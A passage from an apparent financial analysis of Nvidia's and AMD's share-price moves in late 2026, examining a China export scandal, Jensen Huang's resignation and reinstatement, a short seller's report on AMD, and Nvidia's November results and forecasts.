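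Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October, more than three weeks before The New York Times published its report on 29 October, so the report cannot explain the decline that began earlier that month. On 20 November the shares completed their seventh straight losing week, the longest run since 2008. 唐 reported a loss of 46%, or about $2.6 trillion, over the seven weeks. A 46% fall to $125.53 implies a price of about $232 on 2 October. By 30 October the shares had lost between 11% and 15%, so a quarter to a third of the seven-week fall, measured in dollars, came before the scandal or in its first two days.

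### How a share price can fall without a lost order

A share is a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. Investors pay less for distant profits than for money today, and less again for profits they are unsure of. A simple formula for a company that pays out all its profits is

price = next year's profit per share ÷ (required return − growth rate).

The required return is the yearly gain that investors demand for holding the share. In an invented example with figures close to Nvidia's own, profit is $8 a share, growth is 4% a year and the required return is 9%. The price is then 8 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04), or $160. If investors become nervous and demand 10%, the price drops 17% to 8 ÷ (0.10 − 0.04), or $133, even though the company has sold as many chips as before.

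Higher interest rates tend to lower share prices because they make safe government bonds more attractive to investors. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.98% on 10 November to about 5.14% on 13 November, as traders bet that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise rates in December. This would have weighed on Nvidia's shares whoever was chief executive.

The scandal could raise the required return by making the future harder to judge. Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, said it would weigh on the shares until the investigation ended, according to International Business Times. HSBC downgraded Nvidia from "buy" to "hold" and cut its price target, its estimate of what the shares should be worth, from $360 to $170, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026). HSBC did so the day after the resignation and four days before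 the results, so it can't have been responding to new sales figures. Mizuho, a Japanese bank, cut its target only from $250 to $220, which was still 35% above the closing price on 13 November. The two banks' targets differed by $50 a share, and most of that gap must come from how they judged the years ahead.

Investors' growth expectations also depended on who would succeed Jensen Huang. Nvidia had no obvious successor, and investors doubted that anyone else could maintain its partnerships and its financing of customers. Thomas Hayes, the chairman of Great Hill Capital, called the resignation a "short-term death blow to the industry" because he thought that financing was over. If he had been right, Nvidia would have lost orders eventually, but its shares would fall as soon as investors believed him.

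The prospect of tighter export rules can likewise lower the share price before the rules take effect. Investors' expectations for China had little room to fall, because Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter already assumed no revenue there from data centre computing chips. The revenue at risk was in countries such as Malaysia, where companies like Megaspeed buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

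### Lawsuits and investigations

At least one group of shareholders has sued, alleging that Nvidia did not adequately inform investors about its relationship with Megaspeed and the risks to national security, according to International Business Times. *NVIDIA Falls 4% as Board Probe of Jensen Huang Weighs on Shares* (Moadel, 2026) reported that both Jensen Huang and the company were defendants in a suit over the matter. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said the key question was whether shareholders had been misled.

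Shareholders who bring this kind of fraud case in the United States generally have to show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. The daily figures matter only for the third requirement, because a fall after embarrassing news does not show that the company lied. Nvidia's lawyers can point to rising interest rates and the slide in October, while the shareholders can point to the five sessions to 13 November, when Nvidia fell even though the market rose.

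California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had subpoenaed Nvidia to find out whether advanced chips or confidential information had reached China and whether the company had misled investors. The press reported on 20 November that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting.

Damages alone could explain little of the fall. The largest shareholder class action settlement in the United States, over the collapse of the energy company Enron, was about $7.2 billion. A settlement of that size would cost Nvidia about 30 cents for each of its 24.1 billion shares, whereas the share price fell by $61 between 6 and 20 November. Investors had more reason to fear what the inquiries might find, or that the government might restrict Nvidia's sales as a result, than to fear damages.

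### Separating Nvidia's troubles from the AI sell-off

Compared with the rest of the market, Nvidia's shares performed very differently in the week to 13 November and the week to 20 November. In the first week, Nvidia fell 12.75% while the S&P 500 rose 2.5%. AMD and Broadcom rose more than 5% on the day of the resignation, so investors were selling Nvidia in particular.

In the second week, Nvidia fell 23% and the S&P 500 fell 8.6%. Google Finance gives Nvidia a beta of 2.21, meaning that a 1% move in the market has typically come with a move of about 2.2% in Nvidia. On that basis, the market's fall alone would have taken Nvidia down 19%. That leaves only about four percentage points for the company's own troubles, compared with 14 if Nvidia were assumed to move in line with the market.

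On Friday 20 November, Nvidia again fell along with other chip shares. It lost 14%, while the Philadelphia index of chip shares fell 10.7% and AMD and Broadcom each fell more than 10%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) linked Nvidia's drop to the reports about the SEC. However, 楚楚's *英伟达暴泻14%，Anthropic跌8.5%，纳指抹去年内涨幅，标普七连跌，黄金重挫* (2026) noted that the shares were already well down when the news came out. The reports did not say which accounts the SEC was examining, when it had started or whether it would take any action.

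The fall that Friday came from worry about how AI would be funded, not from interest rates. The ten-year yield fell to about 4.9% as frightened investors bought bonds, and traders became slightly less sure of a rate rise in December. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, said the market was repricing AI because of slower data centre construction, scarcer funding and weak growth in technology profits. President Trump also said that day that he would tax companies that built data centres abroad, but he gave no rate or date.

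Some of the biggest losers had no obvious connection with Megaspeed. According to figures EconoTimes took from Bloomberg on the morning of 20 November, the memory maker Sandisk was down 34%, more than Nvidia, and Nebius and Iren, which rent out computing power, were each down more than 35%. A weaker Nvidia might have hurt Nebius, which relies heavily on Nvidia's chips, but the Alice Huang scandal does not easily explain such a large fall in Sandisk's shares.

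From 6 to 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 33% and the S&P 500 fell about 6%. Subtracting the index's fall from Nvidia's leaves 26 points, and subtracting 2.2 times the index's fall leaves 19, so by either measure more than half of the drop was specific to Nvidia. Both figures may be too low. Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the index, and investors sold other AI shares because of its troubles, so subtracting the market's fall may also remove some of the scandal's effect.

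### The results and the reinstatement

On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly sales above forecasts and gave a better outlook than expected for the next quarter. The shares rose in after-hours trading, but the gain did not last through the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reported that minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting, published on 18 November, strengthened expectations of a rate rise. Nvidia's shares fell about 6% over 18 and 19 November.

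Nvidia's good quarter could hardly have settled doubts about the scandal, because it ended on 25 October, four days before the New York Times report. The company's forecast covered the months after the resignation, but only to January, so investors who worried about Nvidia's products or financing in 2028 learned little from it.

Nvidia's shares had their largest one-day percentage gain since May 2003 on 23 November, after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) reported that the company's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion, a one-day record for any company. The board had reinstated Huang but announced no new orders, which suggests that investors had feared the loss of his leadership.

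Not all of the gain reflects his own value to the company. When he resigned, the shares fell only four points after adjusting for the market, partly because investors had expected it. Two days earlier, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at Yale, had given him a 50-50 chance of staying. If the market agreed, the price already reflected half the loss of his value, and the resignation removed the other half. His full value would then be about 8%, far less than the 27 points that his return added.

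Some of the rest was a rebound from Friday's panic, with the memory maker Micron up about 19% and Intel up 16%. The legal risk also looked smaller, because Trump wrote that the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, according to Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026). Investors saw this as a sign that the administration would protect him, and it came the same morning as his return. Lindsey Stewart, a Morningstar analyst, called his return "almost as big a shock as his departure" and thought that many investors would welcome it because of his record.

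The shares fell 5.86% the next day. Maximilian Bong-Maurer, a strategist at Allianz, attributed the fall to worries about data centre spending, inflation and interest rates, and saw no deterioration in the underlying business, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026). At about $155, Nvidia was 17% below its price of 6 November, while the S&P 500 was 2% lower. The gap could no longer be due to the missing chief executive, but it could reflect the investigations, the prospect of stricter export rules and doubts about AI spending.

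### The December hearings and the late filing

Investors at first reacted calmly to the congressional hearings. Nvidia's shares rose 1.37% on 30 November and 2.7% on 1 December, while Jensen Huang was testifying. The company also announced new AI models that day, and technology shares were rising broadly. "When bad headlines stop producing new lows, sellers are running out of ammunition," the technology analyst Luke Lango said in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

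Lango underestimated how much selling remained. On 2 December the shares fell more than 3% while the S&P 500 barely moved. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) attributed the fall to lawmakers who said that Jensen Huang's explanations had not convinced them. The New York Times published its investigation into Nvidia servers at Chinese companies the same day, so the two effects are hard to separate. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, said investors had "basically decided to give Jensen a pass" but that lawmakers and regulators had not. He thought the market was struggling to work out how much the anger in Congress mattered.

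The larger fall came on 4 December, a day after senators questioned Jensen Huang about diverted chips. The news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the SEC, and the shares dropped 7.81%. The filing contains the full, legally required accounts, so missing the deadline gives investors reason to doubt the results a company has already announced. Reports two weeks earlier of an accounting inquiry had already made investors more likely to doubt Nvidia's results.

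But AI shares fell again that day on worries about OpenAI's revenue. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target. A shortfall at OpenAI raises doubts about how much computing power AI companies can afford, which would matter to Nvidia even without the Megaspeed scandal. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8%, so roughly half of Nvidia's loss matched the fall in its sector. Bond yields fell again, which rules out rising interest rates as the cause.

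Nvidia's shares fell another 5.72% on Monday 7 December, while the S&P 500 fell 1.02%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Nvidia, Tesla sell-off deepens* (2026) reported that the company had delayed the filing because of material weaknesses in its internal controls, meaning flaws in its accounting checks that leave a reasonable chance of a significant error going unnoticed. Nvidia had until Wednesday 9 December to file.

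## AMD's share price: the gain of 12 November and what followed

AMD's shares rose 5.86% on 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned, and lost more than that the next day. By 27 November they were 24% below their price the day before he resigned. Some investors bet that AMD would take business from Nvidia, but general swings in AI shares affected AMD's price more. A short seller's report about AMD's own ties to China then gave those investors a reason to doubt their bet.

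The table compares each closing price with the 11 November close, the last before the resignation. Prices marked "about" are calculated, as in the Nvidia table.

| Date | AMD close | AMD on the day | AMD compared with 11 November | Nvidia compared with 11 November | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | $566.42 | −2.1% | +2.4% | — | First report that Megaspeed's chips may have reached China |
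| 5 November | $404.40 | −17.3% | −26.9% | +4.5% | Chip shares plunge |
| 6 November | $449.04 | +11.04% | −18.8% | +7.4% | Chip shares rebound |
| 10 November | $515.21 | — | −6.8% | about −3% | Nvidia's directors hire Joon Kim |
| 11 November | $552.90 | +7.32% | 0 | 0 | AMD wins a Google cloud deal |
| 12 November | $585.30 | +5.86% | +5.9% | −4.3% | Jensen Huang's resignation |
| 13 November | $534.06 | −8.75% | −3.4% | −6.3% | AI hardware shares fall |
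| 19 November | $489.19 | −7.7% | −11.5% | about −16% | Hunterbrook's report on AMD |
| 20 November | below about $440 | over −10% | over −20% | −27.7% | AI shares plunge |
| 24 November | about $430 | about −8% | about −22% | about −11% | Day after the reinstatement |
| 27 November | $418.68 | +3.12% | −24.3% | — | Technology shares rise |

### Why rivals rose on the day of the resignation

Shortly before the market opened on 12 November, AMD was up 0.3%, Broadcom was slightly higher and Intel was down 4%, according to Moadel (2026), in *NVIDIA Sinks 9% on Reports Board Is Preparing to Oust Jensen Huang*. By the close, AMD had gained 5.86% and Broadcom 5.54%. The S&P 500 fell 0.35%, so AMD's market-adjusted return was +6.2 percentage points and Broadcom's was +5.9.

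Ortutay and Huamani (2026) reported in *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance* that Intel also rose that day. Its early fall may reflect its mixed position as a competitor of Nvidia that also hopes to manufacture for it.

Investors expected Nvidia's customers to spread their orders among more suppliers. Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought buyers could become "much more reluctant to concentrate their purchases with a single source". Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe said the resignation could turn "what has effectively been a monopoly into a horse race again".

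Customers could do this by buying AMD's accelerators or designing custom chips with Broadcom's help. But Ruchica S (2026), in *Nvidia Fell 14% After Jensen Huang Quit. Why Did AMD Rise?*, added that extra sales would depend on customers' orders and on whether the rivals could supply enough chips and software.

None of these people named a customer that was leaving Nvidia. Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital told Xinhua that people would switch if Nvidia's chips were "no longer the best" and AMD's or Google's were better. The resignation did not affect the performance of Nvidia's chips, and the company had already settled its designs for the next year or two. Analyst Jay Goldberg pointed out that contracts already covered demand into the following year. Investors who bought AMD because of the resignation were therefore mostly betting on orders for late 2027 or after.

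### How much of the rally came from the scandal

AMD's gain was much larger over five days. Ehsan (2026), in *AMD Just Beat Nvidia by the Widest Margin Since 1999*, calculated that AMD rose 44.7% in the five sessions to 12 November while Nvidia fell 8.5%. The gap of 53.2 percentage points was the widest in AMD's favour since Nvidia went public in January 1999.

That record depends heavily on the starting date. Ehsan measured from the close on 5 November, when AMD had just fallen 17.3% in a day, from $488.78 to $404.40 (Lincoln, 2026, *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 17.3%*). By the close on 12 November, AMD had gained about 20% from its close the day before that fall, but only 3.3% from its close of $566.42 on 29 October (Edgeman, 2026, *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Falls 2.1%*).

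AMD's first big rise in the rally, 11.04% on 6 November, came as chip shares recovered from their worst sell-off since 2020, which Moadel (2026) blamed on political fears in *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound*. Ehsan attributes AMD's rise to its record quarterly revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% from a year earlier, with data centre revenue up about 97%. The rise had little to do with Nvidia's troubles. Nvidia's shares also closed 2.8% higher that day, so investors were not yet abandoning it for AMD.

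The next two sessions are better evidence of a switch. AMD rose 14.7% in total on 9 and 10 November, while Nvidia fell by more than 9%. *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Jumps 7.3%* (Garza, 2026) gives AMD's close on the 10th as $515.21. These were the first two trading days after Nvidia's board opened its investigation, and Ehsan lists no AMD news for either day. Some of AMD's rise may have been a continued recovery from the sell-off.

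On 11 November AMD gained another 7.32%, but this time it had news of its own. The neocloud CoreWeave reported results, Goldman Sachs put AMD on a list of preferred chip shares, and Google agreed to a cloud deal for AMD's EPYC chips, which are server processors, not the accelerators that AMD hoped to sell to Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's shares also rose about 3% that day.

AMD was valued at about 200 times its profit over the past year, according to Ehsan. Investors who pay that much are paying for expected growth, and a small change in their expectations can move the price a lot. AMD's management was forecasting revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027, and Lisa Su, its chief executive, said that "demand is higher than supply". Her remark supports the growth forecast but weakens the idea that AMD would profit quickly from Nvidia's troubles, because any new buyer would have to wait for chips.

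### The reversal on 13 November

24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026) wrongly gives AMD's Thursday close as $535.83, down 8.45%. The 13th was a Friday, and $535.83 is 8.45% below Thursday's actual close of $585.30. The figure is a snapshot from 4:10 p.m. on Friday. Ehsan gives that day's closing price as $534.06, down 8.75%.

AMD's shares rose 5.86% and then fell 8.75%, ending the week 3.4% below their close on 11 November, the day before the resignation. The S&P 500 lost about 0.75% over the same two days.

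One explanation is that investors had begun to worry about Nvidia's role in financing the AI boom. Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, and MarketWatch's *AMD and other chip stocks slide* (2026) reported analysts' concern that the "central bank of AI" would cut back on this funding. That could mean fewer data centres, and so fewer orders for every chip designer, including AMD. On Thursday investors had treated Nvidia's weakness as an opening for its rivals, but by Friday many saw it as a threat to the whole industry.

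Falls in other companies' shares fit that explanation. The server maker Dell, the optical equipment maker Fabrinet and the computing provider Iren each fell more than 7% on the Friday, and none of them competes with Nvidia for accelerator orders. Ehsan suggests a simpler cause, that many late buyers had been chasing a rising price and sold when it started to fall. This probably contributed, because AMD fell much further than Nvidia, which lost 2%.

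AMD finished the week 18.93% higher despite Friday's fall. The Philadelphia index of chip shares had gained 10.6% in the four days to Thursday, even though it includes Nvidia. AMD's remaining gain lasted until 20 November, when the shares fell more than 10%, to below their price two weeks earlier.

### The gains and losses in dollars

AMD's share price rose by a larger percentage on 12 November than Nvidia's fell. But Nvidia was worth more than four times as much, so the changes in the two companies' market value were very different in dollars.

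Nvidia's shares fell by $7.54, which took about $182 billion off the market value of its 24.1 billion shares. AMD's shares rose by $32.40. Dividing Ehsan's figure of $875.9 billion for AMD's market value by the closing price on 13 November gives about 1.64 billion shares, so AMD gained $53 billion, or 29% of Nvidia's loss.

Spatt had predicted that the rivals' gains would be "smaller than Nvidia's losses". AMD's gain on 12 November was smaller than Nvidia's loss, but Broadcom also rose, by 5.54%. For the two rivals' combined gains to match Nvidia's loss, Broadcom's rise would have to be worth about $129 billion, which would require a market value of $2.3 trillion before the rise. Including Intel's gain would lower that threshold a little. Spatt's case was much stronger a day later, because AMD's gain had been wiped out. Over 12 and 13 November together, Nvidia lost about $262 billion in market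 value and AMD lost about $31 billion.

AMD would need to win roughly 3% of Nvidia's revenue, or slightly less, to justify its $53 billion gain in value on the 12th. In the earlier share price formula, if the gap between the required return and the growth rate is five percentage points, that gain requires $2.65 billion of extra profit a year. If AMD kept 25 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it would need about $10.6 billion of extra sales a year. Nvidia's revenue in its latest reported quarter at the time was $96.22 billion, or $385 billion at a yearly rate.

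The assumed gap and profit margin are only illustrations, but the result suggests that investors were making a fairly modest bet. They could have pushed AMD up by 5.86% without believing that Nvidia was collapsing, and the gain could have disappeared without AMD losing much of the business they hoped it would win.

### Hunterbrook's report on AMD

AMD closed at $530.14 on 18 November. The next morning it opened higher and reached $555.01. At 10:27 a.m. Hunterbrook Media published an investigation called "AMD Has Its Own China Problem", concluding that AMD "appears no less at risk from China chip restrictions than Nvidia".

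Hunterbrook's publishing arm, founded in 2023, investigates companies, and an affiliated fund, Hunterbrook Capital, trades on the findings, according to 留学生日报's *糟了！AMD的苏姿丰也“出事”了* (2026). The fund disclosed a short position in AMD, which is a reason to read the report's conclusions with care, although others can check much of its evidence.

The main evidence concerns IEIT Systems, a server maker in Jinan, China. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put IEIT on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology covered by export controls. Hunterbrook examined software updates that IEIT had since published for its servers and found at least six newer versions of AMD's firmware, the code that starts a server's processor before the operating system loads. IEIT published the latest update on 19 October 2026.

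AMD does not offer the code to the public. A manufacturer normally has to do business with AMD and accept its terms to use it, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Stock Dives 15% Over Shortseller Report Alleging Export Control Violations*. IEIT should not have been receiving new versions from AMD without a licence.

Hunterbrook also found a possible route through three other server makers: Maginfra in China, Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres in California. China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that their firmware files were 99.94% identical. Kaytus's audited accounts name IEIT as its ultimate holding company. IEIT's 2022 annual report listed Aivres as a subsidiary under an earlier name, but a later lawsuit over Aivres's ownership was settled without a court ruling on the question.

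None of the three was on the Entity List. If AMD supplied one of them lawfully and that company passed the files to IEIT, AMD may have broken no rule. Hunterbrook acknowledged that its findings did not establish a violation of export law. It did not know whether AMD, a distributor or another partner had supplied the firmware, or whether anyone had a licence.

The evidence is also about software for server processors and doesn't show AMD accelerators arriving in China. IEIT could use new firmware to maintain servers it had built before March 2025. Hunterbrook has nothing comparable to the serial numbers that linked Nvidia servers to particular Chinese companies.

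A second Hunterbrook report criticised AMD's finances. AMD's purchase commitments, which for a chip designer are mostly orders to suppliers, had risen from $12.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.8 billion in September 2026. It held $15.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. AMD had also promised AI customers up to 320 million of its shares and taken on more than $33 billion of guarantees and similar obligations. The promised shares equal about a fifth of existing shares, so issuing them all would noticeably reduce each current shareholder's stake. Hunterbrook argued that AMD was taking more of this risk than Nvidia while holding less cash.

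AMD's shares fell as low as $470.56 after publication. TechPowerUp described a 15% crash in 30 minutes followed by a rebound. The 15% is measured from the morning's high, and the low was 11% below the previous day's close. AMD recovered less than a quarter of the drop from the high, closing at $489.19, and slipped to $472.50 in after-hours trading.

AMD lost about $67 billion of market value that day, according to *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion* (Phillips, 2026). That was more than it had gained on the day Jensen Huang resigned. But Phillips names two other causes. The AI company Anthropic began trading that day, and small investors sold AMD shares to buy Anthropic's. The whole market also opened strongly but closed at its lowest level in months. Falls of this size were common for AMD at the time, as it had dropped by 7% or more on five of the last 15 trading days, including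 this one.

AMD replied that the claims misrepresented its business. Jim Cramer, an American television commentator on shares, called the report a "hitjob", but AMD's shares kept falling. Moadel (2026) reported in *AMD Slides 6% Despite Jim Cramer Calling Hunterbrook Short Report a 'Hitjob'* that AMD was down another 6% on the morning of 20 November, compared with 3% for Nvidia and 2% for Intel. AMD's larger fall suggests that the allegations still worried investors, although its shares often move further than those of the other two.

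### Why Nvidia's export problem can hurt AMD

Export controls generally apply to types of chip, destinations and users, whoever designed the chip. If Congress responds to the Megaspeed allegations with stricter rules, AMD will have to follow them too. This weakens the argument that AMD would gain, which rests on the scandal being a problem for one company.

AMD may have more to lose from new restrictions than Nvidia, relative to its size. In its 2025 financial year it billed $7.75 billion to customers in mainland China and Hong Kong, 22.4% of its revenue. 留学生日报 gives the comparable share for Nvidia as 9.1%. If new restrictions halved these sales, AMD would lose about 11% of its revenue and Nvidia less than 5%. Nvidia had already left data centre computing sales in China out of its forecast.

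These percentages make AMD's risk look more certain than it is. Much of what AMD sells in China is probably ordinary processors for computers and servers, which face looser controls than accelerators. Billing addresses also don't show where chips end up: AMD billed another $4.28 billion to customers in Singapore, and some of those chips may have gone to other countries. Nvidia's 9.1% has the same weakness, because it may not include chips that Megaspeed rented to Chinese customers.

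AMD's other links with China could also attract attention. Hunterbrook noted that AMD earned $67 million in licensing income in 2025 from two blacklisted ventures, and that it relies heavily on Chinese joint ventures to assemble its chips. The licensing income is a tiny share of AMD's revenue, but a congressional committee looking for weaknesses in export enforcement may care more that it came from blacklisted ventures.

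Investors can therefore lose a reason to own AMD even if nobody proves that it did anything wrong. Buyers who leave Nvidia because of its exposure to China have little reason to choose AMD if it seems to carry the same risk, though those who want a second supplier still have a reason to choose it.

### From the reinstatement to early December

Jensen Huang's return was another test of the idea that AMD gained from his absence. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board had rejected his offer to come back only days earlier, so investors had little time to prepare. If they had been holding AMD because Nvidia had lost its leader, they should have sold on 23 November.

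AMD's shares seem to have risen by perhaps 5% to 10% that day, judging from prices before and after. That was less than Intel's 16% or Micron's 19% in the same recovery, which is surprising because AMD had been among the most volatile of these shares. Some investors may have sold AMD to buy back Nvidia, or may still have been uneasy about Hunterbrook's report.

The recovery was brief. 唐 reported that minutes after trading began on 24 November, AMD was down 9.55%, more than Nvidia (6.02%), Intel (5.80%) or Broadcom (4.35%). AMD was down another 8.2% early the next day. International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles 8% For A Second Straight Day* (2026) attributed this to a broad sell-off in chip shares, high valuations and trade restrictions on advanced AI chips. Worry about those restrictions was also holding Nvidia back.

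On 27 November AMD's shares rose 3.12% to $418.68, having traded as low as $370.40 earlier in the month. EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026) found no company news to explain the rise. The shares were 36% below their record of 6 October, the day Nvidia's shares also peaked, but had almost doubled since the start of 2026.

Whether AMD did better than Nvidia depends on when the comparison starts. From 6 to 24 November AMD lost about 4% and Nvidia 17%, which supports the view that investors preferred AMD once the spying allegation was public. But from 11 to 24 November AMD lost about 22% and Nvidia 11%. From the end of October to 24 November, which covers nearly the whole scandal, each lost roughly a quarter of its value.

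AMD's shares would have had to rise 32% from their price on 27 November to regain their level before the resignation. Worries about OpenAI's revenue, which hit technology shares on 4 December, made that harder. OpenAI is a customer of both AMD and Nvidia, so a shortage of money there would threaten both companies' orders.

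## What Nvidia's November results show about orders and customer financing

On 17 November 2026, five days after Jensen Huang resigned, Nvidia reported that its sales had more than doubled in a year. It also raised its growth forecast for the following year, which it would be unlikely to do if it were losing orders. The quarter had ended on 25 October, before the first reports about Alice Huang, so any effect of the scandal could appear only in Nvidia's forecasts and in what Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said about customers.

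Nvidia also helps many customers pay for its chips through investments, guarantees and rental agreements. If the scandal made that help scarcer or less valuable, Nvidia could lose orders even from buyers who had no objection to the company.

### Sales before the scandal

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Data centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110%. Analysts had expected about $109.1 billion in total and $101.9 billion from data centres, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.

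Nvidia divides its data centre customers into two groups. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, bought $60.1 billion of products, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other group, which Nvidia calls AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, includes neoclouds such as CoreWeave and bought $47.5 billion, up 195%.

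The second group was smaller but grew much faster. It must have spent about $16 billion a year earlier, so it contributed about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase in data centre revenue. That is more than half of the increase, and the group includes many of the buyers most dependent on outside money.

### An extra week in the forecast

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to 31 January 2027, plus or minus 3%. Even the bottom of that range, $126.1 billion, was above the $125.1 billion analysts expected. The midpoint appears to be a 12% rise from the previous quarter.

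Most of that rise comes from an extra week, because this quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January, so it needs an extra week every few years. The table gives sales per week, calculated from Nvidia's figures for this quarter and those it published in August.

| Quarter | Weeks | Revenue | Revenue per week | Change in weekly revenue | Gross margin |
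|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2026 | 13 | $81.6bn | $6.3bn | — | 75.0% |
| May–July 2026 | 13 | $96.2bn | $7.4bn | +18% | 75.0% |
| August–October 2026 | 13 | $115.8bn | $8.9bn | +20% | 74.8% |
| November 2026–January 2027 (guidance) | 14 | $130.0bn | $9.3bn | +4% | 71–72% |

Weekly sales would rise by only 4%, after rises of 18% and 20%. Wheatley puts expected growth from a year earlier at about 90%, but weekly sales would grow by about 76%, down from 103% in the quarter just reported.

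Companies often set guidance that they expect to beat. Nvidia beat analysts' revenue forecasts for the previous quarter by 6%. If it beat the midpoint of its guidance by the same margin, weekly sales would rise by about 11%, still well below the recent pace of growth.

Analysts had expected the slowdown, at least if they had allowed for the extra week. Their average forecast of $125.1 billion implied almost no growth in weekly sales. Some may have lowered their forecasts after the resignation, but Nvidia still did better than they expected.

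### Why sales and margins might weaken

The scandal probably did not cause this quarter's slower growth. Most of the accelerators that Nvidia could ship before the end of January were already finished or in production when Jensen Huang resigned. Kress was still saying on 1 December that demand exceeded supply, so Nvidia could probably have sold any cancelled orders to other customers.

Supply is a better explanation. Nvidia was also moving to its Vera Rubin systems, which combine its new Rubin GPUs with its Vera processors. The systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Changing over its main product on that scale could easily have made Nvidia's quarter uneven.

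Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72%. At the midpoint, gross profit would be about $93 billion, up from $87 billion in the previous quarter. But the forecast quarter had an extra week, so Nvidia was forecasting no growth in weekly gross profit, which would be about $6.6 billion, compared with $6.7 billion in the previous quarter.

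Nvidia did not attribute its slower growth or lower margin to the scandal. A scandal could reduce margins if nervous customers used it to bargain for discounts, but Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the following financial year, and new products also tend to cost more to make at first. Wheatley noticed the slower growth but still described the guidance as strong.

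### The forecast for the following year

The forecast for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, is more useful because customers have time to change their plans before then. Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth that year from about 70% to about 75%.

Nvidia's first three quarters plus its new guidance give fiscal 2027 revenue of about $424 billion, and growth of 75% would take that to $741 billion. Analysts' earlier forecasts for the last two quarters implied fiscal 2027 revenue of about $412 billion, which growth of 70% would have taken to $700 billion. Nvidia therefore raised its expected sales by roughly $40 billion, about half from the higher growth rate and half from the higher fiscal 2027 revenue.

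Nvidia made this forecast when it did not expect Jensen Huang to return. Harvey Jones, the chair, told investors on the same call that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). On 1 December, after Huang had returned, Kress reaffirmed the forecast of about 75% growth and said that "everything is completely still intact" (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026).

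So Nvidia's sales forecast was the same with or without him, although its shares had risen 31% on the day he returned. Both make sense if his main value to the company lies after January 2028. Based on the call, Kerravala, an industry analyst, similarly thought Nvidia had shown that it could carry out its existing plans without its founder, but not who would decide what came next.

This is only a forecast, and Nvidia's managers had strong reason to sound confident that week. It is also impossible to tell whether they would have forecast a higher figure, perhaps 80%, without the scandal.

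The target is also ambitious. Fiscal 2028 has only 52 weeks, so sales would have to average about $14.3 billion a week, 54% more than the $9.3 billion in the current quarter's guidance. To reach that average, Nvidia would need to grow by about 18% every quarter. It grew that fast in the middle of 2026, but it now forecasts 4%. If growth has not picked up by the spring of 2027, Nvidia will struggle to reach the target, whether the cause is supply, financing or lost customers.

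### What Nvidia disclosed about orders

Kress said on the call that Nvidia had talked to its customers, suppliers and partners since the resignation and that "they're all 100% behind us". She told CNBC the same day that customers were "all continuing to be with us", according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Interim CEO Says Hyperscalers Still Want More Computing Capacity* (2026). She reported no cancellations.

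These remarks are weak evidence about the longer term. Five days is very little time for a large company to review its plans for buying chips. A customer that depends on Nvidia for next year's chips also has little to gain from telling Nvidia, during a shortage, that it is looking for another supplier. Such a customer could keep all its current orders and place fewer new ones in 2028.

Backlog, the value of goods that customers have ordered but not yet received, would be more informative. Nvidia's largest forward-looking figure instead measures its supply commitments to the companies that make its chips and components. These commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter.

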